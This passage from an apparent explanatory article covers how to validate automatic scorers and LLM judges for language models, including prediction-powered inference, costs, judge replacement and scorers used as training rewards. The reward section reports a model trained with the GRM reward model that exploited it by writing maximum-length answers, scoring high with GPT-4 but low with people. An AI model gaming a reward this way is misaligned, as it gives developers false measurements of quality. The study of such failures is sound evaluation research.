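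Suppose people mark 200 of the biased judge's own answers and find that 71% are right, which is higher than the true 66.7% by chance. The judge passes 79% of this sample but 76.7% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample contains too many right answers. With the best $\lambda$ for this case, 0.68, the estimate is $71+0.68\times(76.7-79)$, or 69.4%. The judge's leniency doesn't bias the estimate because it affects both pass rates equally.

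The table shows the margins of error (95%) in the example with 200 labels per system and unlimited automatic scores.

| Method | Rival's accuracy | Judge's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±6.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.4 points | ±8.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points | ±5.2 points |

For the judge's own answers, the correction formula does worse than human marks alone. PPI++ does better than human marks alone for both systems, making 200 labels as useful as about 490 for the rival and 320 for the judge. Even so, the margin of error on the difference between the systems is about 6.6 points, almost as large as the false lead in the judge's scores.

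The gain depends on how well the scorer agrees with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human preferences between chatbot replies. If people had only two options and chose each equally often, 100 human labels plus unlimited GPT-5.2 verdicts would be worth only about 116 human labels. The paper therefore trains a classifier to predict which comparisons the judge will get right.

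PPI can also produce a usable ranking from few labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports that with 5% of the answers labelled, PPI's ranking of models had a Spearman correlation with the true ranking of 0.77 on difficult science questions and 0.79 on competition mathematics. PPI's intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time.

PPI++ estimates can still be far off when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and three of the four intervals missed the true value.

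PPI also requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers that the developer wants to assess. If people label only the difficult ones, the result is biased. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula still works when the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the answers being assessed, provided that the judge's error rates are the same on both. The formula is therefore more suitable for an old labelled set, and PPI++ for a fresh sample.

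Leaderboards often use earlier votes to choose which models people compare next. This breaks an assumption behind most versions of PPI. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for that case.

### Cost and repeatability

BERT-as-a-Judge takes 200 milliseconds to score an answer on a laptop processor, so it can score 10,000 answers in about 33 minutes at almost no cost. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that 100,000 labelled examples were enough to train it for multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and the training took two GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that Warner and colleagues assume for renting a GPU, training a new version would cost about $4, not counting the labels.

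The cost of a hosted LLM judge depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and writes. At illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 costs $0.003 per answer, or $30 for 10,000 answers. If it writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning first, the total is about $180. Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of calls, and using a panel of five judges multiplies it by five.

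Real costs vary just as widely. When Warner and colleagues ran five hosted models on the same medical questions, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the others, mainly because they wrote so much reasoning. For short answers with references, spending more may not improve the scoring. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, reasoning didn't make the LLM judges more accurate, and judges with more than about 10 billion parameters were hardly better than smaller ones.

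Developers need human labels to validate any automatic scorer, and those labels can easily cost more than running the scorer. At five minutes each, 200 labels take nearly 17 hours. A cheap scorer therefore saves the most money when developers validate it once and use it many times.

Repeatability is the stronger argument for simple scorers. A developer can keep a copy of a ROUGE package, an encoder or an open-weight LLM judge indefinitely, but the provider of a hosted judge can update or withdraw it at any time.

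An update to the judge can look like a change in the system under test. If a new version of the biased judge passed 20% of its own wrong answers instead of 40%, the system's score would fall from 76.7% to 70.0%, even though the answers were the same.

Developers also replace judges by choice. Warner and colleagues found HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, slow and expensive, so they used GPT-5 mini instead. The change was sensible, but their scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original grader.

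A developer who has kept the old human labels doesn't need new ones to replace a judge. Fiedler notes that the new judge can grade the answers already labelled, which gives its error rates. The developer should then use it to rescore the saved answers of every system in the comparison, because scores from two different judges shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line. If the company announces in advance that it will withdraw the old judge, the developer can run both judges on the same answers for a while to see how far the scores will shift.

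### Scores as training rewards

Developers also use scorers to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a *reward*, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Scorers need to be much more reliable for training than for measurement, because the model learns to produce answers that the scorer wrongly rewards. A scoring error that rarely matters in ordinary answers can then become common.

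In a widely used method called GRPO, only the differences within a group of answers count. If $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, an answer with reward $r$ gets an *advantage* of

$$A=\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Rewards of 0.20, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.22 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. If four answers get different ROUGE scores only because of small, accidental differences in wording, training gives those differences as much weight as real differences in quality.

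Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards for long answers: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, GRM and PrefBERT. GRM is a 3-billion-parameter reward model that uses no reference. PrefBERT, which the researchers built, is a 150-million-parameter cross-encoder trained on 19,000 human and model ratings of answers against references. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5 3B's answers that scored at least four out of five after training with each reward. GPT-4 judged the whole test set, and four of the researchers judged a sample of 150 prompts.

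| Reward | Average length | Good answers: GPT-4 | Good answers: people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 194 words | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 182 words | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 180 words | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 258 words | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| GRM | 710 words | 71.6% | 31.7% |

The model trained with GRM learned to write long answers, reaching the 1,024-token maximum within 60 training steps. GPT-4 gave it the highest score of the five, but people put it below the starting model. An LLM judge that shares the reward's weakness can't detect that the model has exploited it.

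ROUGE-L and BERTScore failed less severely. Training with them made the model worse in GPT-4's evaluation and slightly better in the human one, but the human sample is too small to establish a four-point gain. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, which suggests that it gave the model little to learn from.

PrefBERT did best in the human evaluation, although its lead is uncertain. Its overall figure of 51.0% is lower than its figure for any of the three datasets combined to produce it (55% to 60%), so the paper's table probably contains an error. When the same people *ranked* the answers, PrefBERT and ROUGE-L were practically tied, with estimated win rates of 17.4% and 17.1%.

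*BLEUBERI* is more favourable to word overlap. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with BLEU as the reward, using 5,000 prompts on which the model's first answers had little overlap with the references. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when trained with a reward model and 35.3 with random rewards. Computing BLEU was also up to 48 times faster than running the reward model.

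An LLM judge scored those benchmarks, so the human check matters more. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with a reward model. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases respectively. The second researcher preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so the results are consistent with rough equality or a small disadvantage for BLEU. The training prompts were mostly about writing, and BLEU agreed poorly with people on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look completely different.

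The starting point probably explains much of the contrast with PrefBERT's results. Chang and colleagues began with a model that had no official instruction training, and it could learn from their references how to answer well. Li and colleagues began with a model that already followed instructions, and their references included casual Reddit posts and answers from a much older model, so moving closer to those references may not have improved its answers.

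Shi and colleagues compared ROUGE and BERTScore with a model judging its own answers. They first trained two models directly on 60,000 references that DeepSeek-V3 generated for about $40. Each model then wrote five answers to every prompt, and the scorer picked the best and worst for further training. The table shows the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH).

| Reward | Llama 3 8B: AE | Llama 3 8B: AH | Qwen2.5 7B: AE | Qwen2.5 7B: AH |
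|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained on references only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Self-preference is less of a problem here than when a judge compares its own answers with another model's, because the same model wrote all five answers. The judge's general preferences still affect which answer it picks. LLM judges also scored both benchmarks, so some of self-judging's advantage over ROUGE may come from preferences the model shares with those judges.

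Self-judging also needed far more computation. Comparing five answers in pairs takes ten judgments per prompt, or 600,000 in total. Scoring each answer separately takes only 300,000 scores, which BERT-as-a-Judge could produce in about 17 hours on a laptop if it scored these longer answers as quickly as short ones.

ROUGE or BLEU is a reasonable reward when the references are clearly better than the model's current answers and the task isn't mathematics. Once the model's answers are about as good as the references, a trained scorer or an LLM judge that sees a reference is better. LLM judges can be gamed too, so whichever reward a developer uses, people should compare answers from before and after training without knowing which are which.
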